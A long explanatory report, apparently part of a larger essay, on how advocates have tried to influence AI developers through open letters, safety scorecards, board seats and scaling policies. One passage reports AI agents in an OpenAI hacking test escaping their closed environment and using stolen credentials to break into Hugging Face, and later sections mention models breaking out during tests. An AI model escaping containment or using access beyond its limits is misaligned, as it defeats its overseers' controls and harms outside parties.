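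thezvi admired the wording for this reason. The organisers had separated preparing to intervene from intervening, avoided the word "pause", and never spelled out how bad the outcome could be. Nate Soares of MIRI thought they had conceded too much. He compared the letter's opening, which says that AI could help to create a much better future, with engineers who promote a bridge's benefits while experts argue over whether its chance of collapse is small or overwhelming. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which one reader could take to mean today's security failures and another the replacement of humanity by machines. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

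The two judged the letter by different standards. Its ambiguity helped gather signatures but left someone else to decide what "pacing" meant. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the idea had become popular although nobody knew how to carry it out. As a result, opponents could accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters could promise benefits that no actual policy would deliver. He worried that politicians would eventually choose a flawed version because no better one was ready.

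Outside researchers had begun to work out what pacing would involve. Eight days after the launch, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given country or in the world. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) later proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among serving customers, safety work and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figures. A regulator could then limit the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers.

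They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Unlike the employees' letter, their proposal is precise enough that a company could be caught breaking it. But it would be much harder to get more than a thousand employees and two developers to agree on a 15% cap.

A strong request can still attract many signatures. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed it. Members of the public lose nothing by signing. A demanding request mainly deters the people who would have to carry it out, whose signatures a developer would find hardest to ignore.

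### What followed the letters of 2023

Governments were very active on AI in the year after the first two letters. Aguirre lists President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the government, the British summit at which 28 countries promised to cooperate, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI law. The White House also got voluntary safety promises from the companies, which Aguirre dismissed as "not nearly up to the task".

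Only a small and uncertain part of this can be credited to the letters. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 shortly before the pause letter, and millions of people could see for themselves what the technology did. Axios described regulators in Europe and China as racing to finish their rules, so they had already started on them. The two letters also came out too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

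The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, but a single poll can't show whether the pause letter had changed anyone's mind. The institute reported a more direct effect, though one far short of a pause. It said that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to urge its member states to adopt ethical principles for AI more quickly.

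### What followed the letter of 2026

A week before the employees published their letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. During an internal test of hacking ability, the agents escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

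The break-in, rather than the letter, could plausibly explain almost everything that came afterwards. Altman said that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and he told a podcast that society might need time to adapt to the new capabilities. He would probably have said much the same without the letter. The break-in may also have led many people to sign. But it cannot explain Anthropic's position, which the company had published seven weeks earlier. David Krueger, the AI professor who had warned about researchers' dependence on industry, guessed that many people had signed out of a general unease with several causes.

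By December 2026 the US government had done little of what the employees asked. TVW reported that the government relied on a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screened new models before release. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two countries would begin talks by November. This looked like at least a possible start to the international effort in the letter. But when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, the agreement they reached, as described in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was about keeping people involved in military decisions and did not cover the speed of development.

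Trump opposed pacing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needed in the Senate after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, but that it would be very hard to override a presidential veto, which would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The public was already on the employees' side. In an early October poll quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Many of the 64% had other worries, such as jobs and electricity use, so little of the figure can be attributed to the letter.

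The companies did sometimes slow down. OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security around Astra, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November, and that Amodei asked for a law that would let the government halt dangerous development. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first.

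The letter did not necessarily cause Anthropic's delay, even though the delay came later. Amodei had signed the letter himself, so both probably reflect what he already believed. The shared vocabulary is also poor evidence of influence. The title of his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", sounds like the employees' letter, but Nolan's account of Anthropic's research in June already describes the company warning that the world lacked tools to "deliberately pace" AI. The employees may have taken the phrase from the company.

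The clearest effects were on people outside the companies' management. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had spent most of a week developing proposals in response to the letter, so without it that work might have come later or not at all. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to learn that employees of competing labs agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government did.

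The companies would have to be careful about how they did this, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. In November, three lawyers published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). This legal risk is another reason the employees addressed the government, which can permit or require what companies may not arrange among themselves.

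### The scientists' appeal of October 2026

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI. The Russian-language report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* ("400 scientists demanded international oversight of advanced AI models") says they also asked that developers physically disconnect models from outside networks during dangerous tests, that independent experts supervise those tests, and that someone keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. A professor at the University of Toronto said the letter was a direct response to concern about models that broke out during testing, so the organisers themselves attributed the letter to events like the one at Hugging Face.

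Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, replied that the EU's AI law already gave enough protection. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, did not sign. He considered the break-outs engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, disconnecting the test machines would be a sensible fix. People could support the scientists' request without first agreeing about extinction, and an inspector could check whether a developer had complied.

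## Asking developers to publish and defend their plans

Most of what developers publish about safety describes their intentions, which are harder to check than concrete facts such as whether a test machine is disconnected. Some critics have therefore pressed companies for plans that outsiders can check. In early 2023, a researcher commenting on a draft asked OpenAI for more detail. The British government questioned leading companies that autumn, and since 2024 advocates have published scorecards that grade the whole industry.

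### OpenAI's plan of February 2023

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) explained how OpenAI hoped to reach AGI safely. The company planned to keep releasing weaker systems before then, so that society could adapt gradually and OpenAI could learn while the stakes were low.

Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares of MIRI, who left comments throughout. Altman probably wanted criticism, since people seldom send a draft to a well-known opponent for any other reason, though Soares does not quote any invitation to criticise. Altman then changed several sentences that Soares had queried. Soares later published his comments beside the old and new wording, leaving out some deleted passages at Altman's request.

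The draft included a promise that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. Soares called this "vague enough that i don't quite understand what it's saying" and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman added three words, "around continuous deployment". They clarify which plans would change, but they also limit the promise to OpenAI's releases, when it had seemed to cover everything the company did. Altman still didn't specify what would count as a shift, who would decide, or what OpenAI would do next. A checkable version might read: "If outside testers find that a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, we will withdraw it within seven days and publish the finding."

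In another sentence, OpenAI said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. Soares welcomed this, but later added that the company probably needed to become cautious faster, and that approving of a sentence did not mean he thought OpenAI would live up to it. A company can describe itself as increasingly cautious whatever it does. Outsiders could more easily tell whether it was keeping its word if it published how many weeks it had tested each model before release and promised never to test the next one for less time.

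Soares most clearly influenced a passage about research. The draft said that work on safety and work on more capable models often had to advance together. Soares replied that capabilities were far ahead, and that people would die if the ratio between the two didn't change. The published version adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. The shared word "ratio" suggests that Altman was answering him. But nobody has a unit for either kind of progress, so nobody could show that OpenAI had failed to do this. OpenAI could instead have promised to spend a stated share of its computing power on safety research and to report the figure every year.

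Elsewhere, criticism made the text vaguer. The draft said that gradual releases would "avoid" humanity having only one chance to get AGI right. Soares doubted that they would help, and Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize". Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences so that people with other views could accept them, without changing his position much on the important disagreements. He partly blamed himself for mixing his objections with so much praise that they may have looked minor, and he published blunter versions of many of them.

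The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future point while it keeps drilling. He worried that even an honest company would wait for a final proof of crisis that never came. Stating in advance what would trigger action would remove this excuse. OpenAI wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it had still not published its own eight months later, when the British government asked.

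### The British request of October 2023

Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain asked leading developers to describe their safety policies under nine headings. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists them:

- how the company would manage risk as its models became more capable
- how it tested them
- what it reported to governments and users
- how it protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
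- how outsiders could report flaws
- how it labelled AI-generated material
- what research it did on risks
- how it watched for misuse
- how it controlled its training data

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered. The government published the answers on 27 October 2023, along with a list of 42 practices it thought such companies should follow.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues immediately compared the two. Their group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. The maximum score was 84, and at least two people checked every score. Soares also ranked the answers, with help from Matthew Gray, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Neither review covered Inflection.

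| Company | Share of points | Soares's ranking | Main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | Said little about auditing its training data, apparently because it misread the question |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | Had not finished its policy on more capable models |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | Referred to OpenAI's policy, which was unfinished |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | Had not finished that policy |
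| Amazon | 58% | 5 | Did not commit to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | Weak on securing weights and monitoring misuse, partly because it released models openly |

Soares would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He and Gray ranked DeepMind above Microsoft, although the two companies tied on points. Gray did so because Microsoft's answer never mentioned biological weapons, nuclear risks or catastrophes of any kind, whereas DeepMind's was plainly written with such dangers in mind. A checklist of 42 equally weighted items can miss a difference like that. Soares ranked OpenAI second because he gave it credit for discussing the right problems, but it came fourth on points because it lost marks for an unpublished document.

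The request exposed gaps. No company met the standards for being ready to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse or for inviting outsiders to examine its training data. But every company met the standard for conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely. Gray found little to evaluate unless a company resisted a question or answered it foolishly. He asked whether it mattered that one company paid up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000.

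### Why companies answered a government

The government did not explain why seven companies replied, but there are several likely reasons. The government could pass laws, and the summit gave the companies a deadline and an audience of other governments. All the answers were listed on one page, where a missing name would have been obvious. The request was also easy to meet, since it set no pass mark and each company could fill in the nine headings as it liked. Soares's comments, by contrast, had reached one executive in private, with no deadline and no rivals answering the same questions.

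The request wasn't responsible for everything in the answers. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy the month before, and OpenAI and DeepMind were already drafting theirs. Several of the companies had also made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July. Still, in *On the UK Summit*, thezvi called the answers an excellent development because even Meta had replied and critics could now compare the companies and press them for more.

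At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people noticed which companies had a policy but paid almost no attention to its contents or whether the company was following it.

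### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had helped grade the answers to the British request, ran a site called AI Lab Watch. The site graded developers on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes and collected their commitments so that readers could compare these with what the developers did. He also wrote a list of questions for the developers.

A reader asked Stein-Perlman to cover lobbying, including whether OpenAI had worked against the European Union's AI law. He at first doubted the value of this, because a company might honestly support a law in public while privately trying to fix mistakes in it. After looking into it, he concluded that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all lobbied to weaken the law, and that OpenAI's lobbying was inconsistent with its public statements. By July 2024 his site had pages on policy advocacy and on integrity.

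Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought the scorecard was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on anyone. It was presented as covering extreme risks in general, but he thought it mostly rewarded precautions against AI that escapes human control. Startups scored higher on security than Google and Microsoft, which had protected valuable data for much longer, and companies earned many points for promises they could easily break. Stein-Perlman disputed some details but called the criticism very helpful. An adviser to the project also found that, in the section on releasing models, companies lost points for sharing their weights even when they had good grounds for thinking it safe, and Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw.

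Sometimes he could get answers without a company's help. In May 2024 he wrote that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to give Anthropic some independent oversight, might be powerless, and that the company should share the details. Sixteen days later he published new details from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, a legal document that an American company files with the state where it is registered. Most of his questions remained open.

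He made a new scorecard in May 2025 and last updated AI Lab Watch that September. Maintaining a site like this takes far more work than signing a letter, and nobody was obliged to take over when he stopped.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, runs the largest scorecard still in operation. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the categories they knew about.

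The governance category, for example, has four indicators, covering the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, how good that policy is, and whether staff can raise concerns safely in practice. Each expert weighs these as they see fit and gives one letter grade. The institute converts the grades to numbers (A is 4, B is 3, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about a third of a point) and averages them. The individual grades are confidential, but suppose five experts gave Meta C−, C−, D+, D and D. The average would be (1.7 + 1.7 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 5, or 1.34, which is a D+, the grade Meta actually received. The experts found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

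The overall score is the average of the six categories. The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
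| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. If five experts graded each category, one expert lowering one grade by a single step would reduce the overall score by 0.01 (0.3 / (5 × 6)). Three such changes would explain the whole drop. The panel had also gained a member since December.

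Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward cooperation with the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's questions, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights and let customers build their own safeguards. Axios also noted that several of the experts were known for their concern about advanced AI. A sceptical panel may well have graded every company harshly, but that alone would not explain why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral.

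### Whether anyone changed because of a score

The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put companies under "reputational pressure" to improve. The only evidence that they affect developers comes from the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside the companies. He also pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little interest at first. He may be right, but he runs the index and named no decision that a company had changed.

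Participation is weak evidence too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported in December 2025 that five companies had taken part. Five took part again in 2026, but xAI stopped answering, and its score fell sharply. Some of that fall may be due to its failure to answer rather than worse conduct.

Most scores fell, and the average for the eight companies in both editions dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. Only Meta improved. The institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military work, which may have lowered some grades. It credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but also noted that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Those laws explain the added detail at least as well as the index does.

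The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers measure how much AI developers disclose, has the same problem with changing standards. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) ("AI companies' transparency plunges from 58 to 40 points") reports that the average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, however, the researchers added indicators and companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Buolamwini and Raji, by contrast, could measure an improvement because they tested the same products on the same photographs twice.

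### Why few people do this work

One writer on LessWrong argued in 2024 that people have too little incentive to criticise the labs. Many hope to work at one, the writer said, so the harshest critics tend to be people who have given up on such jobs. The writer also thought that the labs and Open Philanthropy, which favoured strategies the labs liked, controlled much of the field's money, and that holding unpopular views was risky because people won jobs and status for "good judgment". The writer found criticism easier after spending more time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to the companies.

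Stein-Perlman partly agreed about jobs and influence, but he thought Open Philanthropy liked good criticism. He said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about AI Lab Watch, though he acknowledged that he would mostly hear from people who approved. He also wished the writer would think of the work as evaluation, which has to be accurate and should record what the labs do well.

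The writer was pleased that AI Lab Watch was well received, but suggested this was because it posed little threat to anyone. People minded a detailed comparison less than an attack on the idea of letting companies write their own safety policies, and Anthropic in particular was winning the comparison.

Both accounts could be true. A ranking always benefits the company at the top, and the others can hope to move up, but someone who says that no company should be building this technology offers them nothing. Stein-Perlman's experience therefore shows that critics can publish a careful comparison without being shunned, but it is little evidence of what happens to people who oppose building the technology at all.

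His advice about giving credit is still sound, because a company would have no reason to improve its answer if critics gave every answer the same grade. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists recent progress for six of the nine companies, including OpenAI's regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use of its models.

### Good prose and vague promises

Groups that grade AI companies on safety depend heavily on what the companies choose to write. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company with a large policy staff can produce a better document than a rival with the same safeguards.

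Anthropic's grades show how this can mislead. In February 2026 the company revised its scaling policy and weakened its promise to pause. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for such retreats, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B− in July. The experts use no fixed weights, so nobody outside the panel can tell why. Perhaps they gave more weight to the new policy's detail and its commitment to outside audits than to the weakened promise. Axios still put the retreats in its headline, which it could do only because the earlier promises were in writing.

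If graders penalise companies for withdrawing promises, a company may decide to promise less. Suppose a precise promise earns it 0.3 points more than a vague one, and withdrawing the promise later loses it a full point. Precise wording is then worthwhile only if the company thinks it has less than a 30% chance of withdrawing. A cautious company that can't predict its rivals' behaviour will write vaguely, and so will a company that never meant to act. Graders can change this by giving vague promises no credit. If that raised the advantage of precision to 0.7 points, a company could accept a risk of up to 70%.

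Advocates can also praise a company for making a prediction that might fail. Gray thought OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years was wildly unrealistic, but he appreciated it because outsiders could see whether it failed, and he wanted other companies to publish similar plans.

Another remedy is to examine a company's reasoning instead of counting its policies. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that developers' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly didn't support the conclusions the companies drew from them. A company can answer that objection only with better evidence or a weaker claim, not with more commitments.

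Some advocates think this attention to internal policies is misplaced, because investors and suppliers of computing power will push any leading AI company to maximise profit, whatever its written policies. Soares didn't go that far, but he argued that MIRI and everyone else should care about how companies behave rather than what they write for governments. He proposed panels of independent actuaries, the people who calculate risks for insurers, to estimate how dangerous each company was. In principle, the company would immediately pay a premium to the people it put at risk, and it couldn't lower that premium by writing better documents. But the actuaries would have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from, and they would need to see much more than developers now publish.

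## Private influence: a seat on OpenAI's board and the drafting of safety policies

Some advocates have tried to learn more than developers publish by working from the inside. In 2017 a foundation obtained a seat on OpenAI's board, and in 2023 a small group of researchers drafted the idea behind the industry's safety policies. In October 2026 six outside evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices. These arrangements gave advocates information and influence that an open letter could not, but very little power to stop a company that changed its mind.

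### What $30 million bought

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger partnership, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation thought that if anyone built transformative AI within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing the risk. It also expected to learn about the field, meet leading researchers and make safety work more respectable among them.

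The plan assumed that OpenAI's leaders broadly shared the foundation's views. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, while the foundation thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove safer. By 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreements, though it wouldn't have been surprised if new ones arose.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected OpenAI wanted the foundation's endorsement more than its cash. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought the foundation was allying itself socially with OpenAI in exchange for the seat, with each vouching for the other.

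Open Philanthropy planned to assess, at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum later asked how the foundation had used the seat, nobody offered an example. Someone who wrote as one of the funders had reread messages from 2016 and questioned Karnofsky, and reported that he had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This person added that one director's influence is hard to isolate. Another commenter remembered a foundation employee saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Those improvements may have been important, but outsiders have only this second-hand recollection as evidence of them.

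Critics of the grant also worried that it had sped OpenAI up. One commenter compared the company's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where one ball in a hundred is a model impressive enough to attract big investors. The thirty draws covered by the grant would give a 26% chance of at least one such model (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford a hundred draws, the grant raised its chance from 63% to 73%. The funder replied that OpenAI's original donors had in theory promised up to $1 billion, which would make the difference negligible. The funder thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round a little before 2019.

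### Helen Toner's paper and the removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, but other directors shared his concerns. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Helen Toner, one of the directors and a researcher at Georgetown University, co-published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. The paper is about costly signals, which are actions that a company would lose too much by taking if it didn't mean what it said. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the race it may have started, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude.

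Altman was angry about the paper. In an email that Futurism quotes from the New York Times, he complained that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. His complaint was reasonable, because most companies expect directors to raise complaints in the boardroom, and an investigator could quote a director's paper against the company.

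According to Toner, Altman then started lying to other directors to push her off the board. Fortune (2024) reported her account and got no comment from OpenAI. A source similarly told the New Yorker that Altman had set directors against each other. The email shows that he was angry about the paper, but not that he lied.

Toner described the paper as the last of many disputes. She said that Altman always had an innocent explanation for whatever worried the board, and that after years of this the four directors who voted to dismiss him no longer believed what he told them. Newspapers reported that complaints from senior employees and a stalemate over whom to add to the board also contributed to the dismissal.

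Altman was out for four and a half days. Employees, some of whom had been about to cash in their shares, threatened to resign together and follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that a company lawyer pressured Toner with what she called an intimidation tactic. According to The Decoder, she responded that the nonprofit could in principle achieve its mission without the commercial arm. This probably didn't reassure staff whose jobs and shares depended on that arm. Toner and other directors eventually resigned, and Altman returned.

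The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but needed the staff and the main investor to accept the decision. They also failed to explain it. Toner at first declined to give details and didn't tell her story publicly until May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The directors had spent years raising concerns in private, which left them without a public record to point to, so most employees had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew without being able to check the accusation against him.

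### The argument over gentle pushback

Safety advocates took the episode as a test of whether they could influence developers from the inside. One of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating itself with OpenAI, believing that board seats would give it influence. The writer wanted to keep cooperating with developers, but thought advocates also needed the ability to penalise them, as Microsoft and the employees had. A company that deals with the same people year after year has little reason to keep its commitments to them if they never respond when it breaks one.

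The post suggested an open letter, a long investigation of Altman's conduct, more government scrutiny, and private social pressure on the employees who had demanded the board's resignation. Their names were public, and the writer knew many of them. The writer planned to have a "gentle but probing conversation" with each about why they had signed before hearing the board's reasons. The post compared them to ExxonMobil employees who, without knowing what the dispute is about, threaten to resign unless the company sacks its environmental board.

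The first commenter advised great caution, arguing that Altman was a very experienced political player who had just outmaneuvered two senior members of the movement. The commenter thought amateurs who took him on would probably make things worse and should try easier fights first. The commenter also said that some of the proposals were fairly aggressive and that the writer should admit it.

Someone else replied that the directors had lost a contest inside OpenAI, where many people's money and careers depended on moving fast, while politicians might gain votes by supporting regulation. This was a good answer about government, but it did not apply to private conversations with OpenAI's staff, who still had the same jobs and shares. Another commenter thought the friendliness itself had done harm, because ordinary people could not understand why anyone who feared extinction would help the companies.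 A third recommended training in techniques such as deep canvassing, where the canvasser mostly listens and asks about personal experience.

In another discussion about OpenAI, on LessWrong, a commenter defended private conversation. The commenter argued that outsiders don't know the company's plans, so much of their public advice is useless to it. Employees who see friends plotting against them may also cut off contact, and people who hear a bad argument first become harder to persuade with a good one. The reply was that no private forum spanning several organisations keeps a record of what people said, whereas a comment thread does. The history of the board seat supports this reply, because if Karnofsky did win concessions from OpenAI, later advocates could not learn how he did it or notice if the company withdrew them.

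### Drafting the first scaling policies

ARC Evals, the research group that became METR in December 2023, tried to influence several companies at once by giving them a policy to adopt. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group set out five questions that a good frontier safety policy would answer:

- Which test results would show that it may be unsafe to continue?
- Which safeguards does the company need in the meantime?
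- How will it test for early warning signs?
- Will it pause if its safeguards fall behind?
- How can outsiders tell whether it is following the policy, and how can it change the text?

Under the restrictions, a company that couldn't prevent a model from helping an amateur make a biological weapon would not be allowed to release the model or use it internally. If the company's security was too weak to protect such a model's weights from theft, it would have to stop developing more models of this kind until its security improved.

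ARC Evals also described an exception under which the company might continue if rivals carried on recklessly and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

Very little has been published about the private stage. ARC Evals wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties". It credited Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later wrote that he had worked with the group in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. None of them has said which companies they pitched it to first, what those companies objected to, or what they removed to win the companies over.

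The evidence of influence is still better than for any of the open letters. When Anthropic released the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, it wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic would probably have published something anyway, since it had announced in March that it planned to make commitments of roughly this kind. ARC Evals posted its own explanation a week after the policy came out, so most other advocates could comment on the idea only after a company had adopted it.

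These outsiders were also unusually well connected. Karnofsky and Christiano had shared a house with Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Their success shows that a company may adopt a detailed proposal from people it trusts, but it might not have agreed to meet a stranger with the same proposal.

OpenAI published a similar policy before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but both companies were already drafting their policies when the British government asked about them in October 2023, and the request gave them another reason to finish.

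### The public argument of October 2023

After Anthropic published its policy, advocates argued about whether the approach helped. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), by elifland, lists one supporter's "RSPs are pauses done right" and an opponent's answer, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

Supporters saw the policies as a form of pause that people could agree on. People who think AI could kill everyone expect tests to reveal dangerous abilities soon, so for them a promise to stop when that happens is nearly as good as a promise to stop now. Those who think the danger is exaggerated lose little by making the same promise, because they expect the tests to find nothing. Karnofsky hoped the policies would win much broader agreement than the call for an immediate pause had, and that this would lead to well-designed regulation.

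Opponents feared that legislators would accept the companies' promises in place of laws. They also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes that there is a responsible way to scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, complained that people defended the kind of ideal policy ARC Evals had described, when the only real example was Anthropic's.

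The campaign group ControlAI called the policies counterproductive "safety-washing", and a group affiliated with Conjecture ran advertisements against safety efforts it considered too timid. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that scaling policies were insufficient but thought that calling them harmful could discourage companies from adopting any. The employee had already discussed the disagreement privately with another advocate. Another critic of Conjecture's approach argued that a small group with unusually pessimistic views should not take actions that most reasonable people in the field thought could go badly wrong.

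The opponents did get one text changed after a month of public argument. ARC Evals had originally called scaling policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. On 26 October it replaced this with a claim that widespread adoption would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual. It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation, and it linked to the original version. Readers can't tell whether the private consultations also changed any company's draft.

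### Anthropic's third version

In its first safety policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer quotes it. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

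Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't regard as binding but promises to grade itself against in public. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report on how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. Outside experts must review this report for sufficiently capable models.

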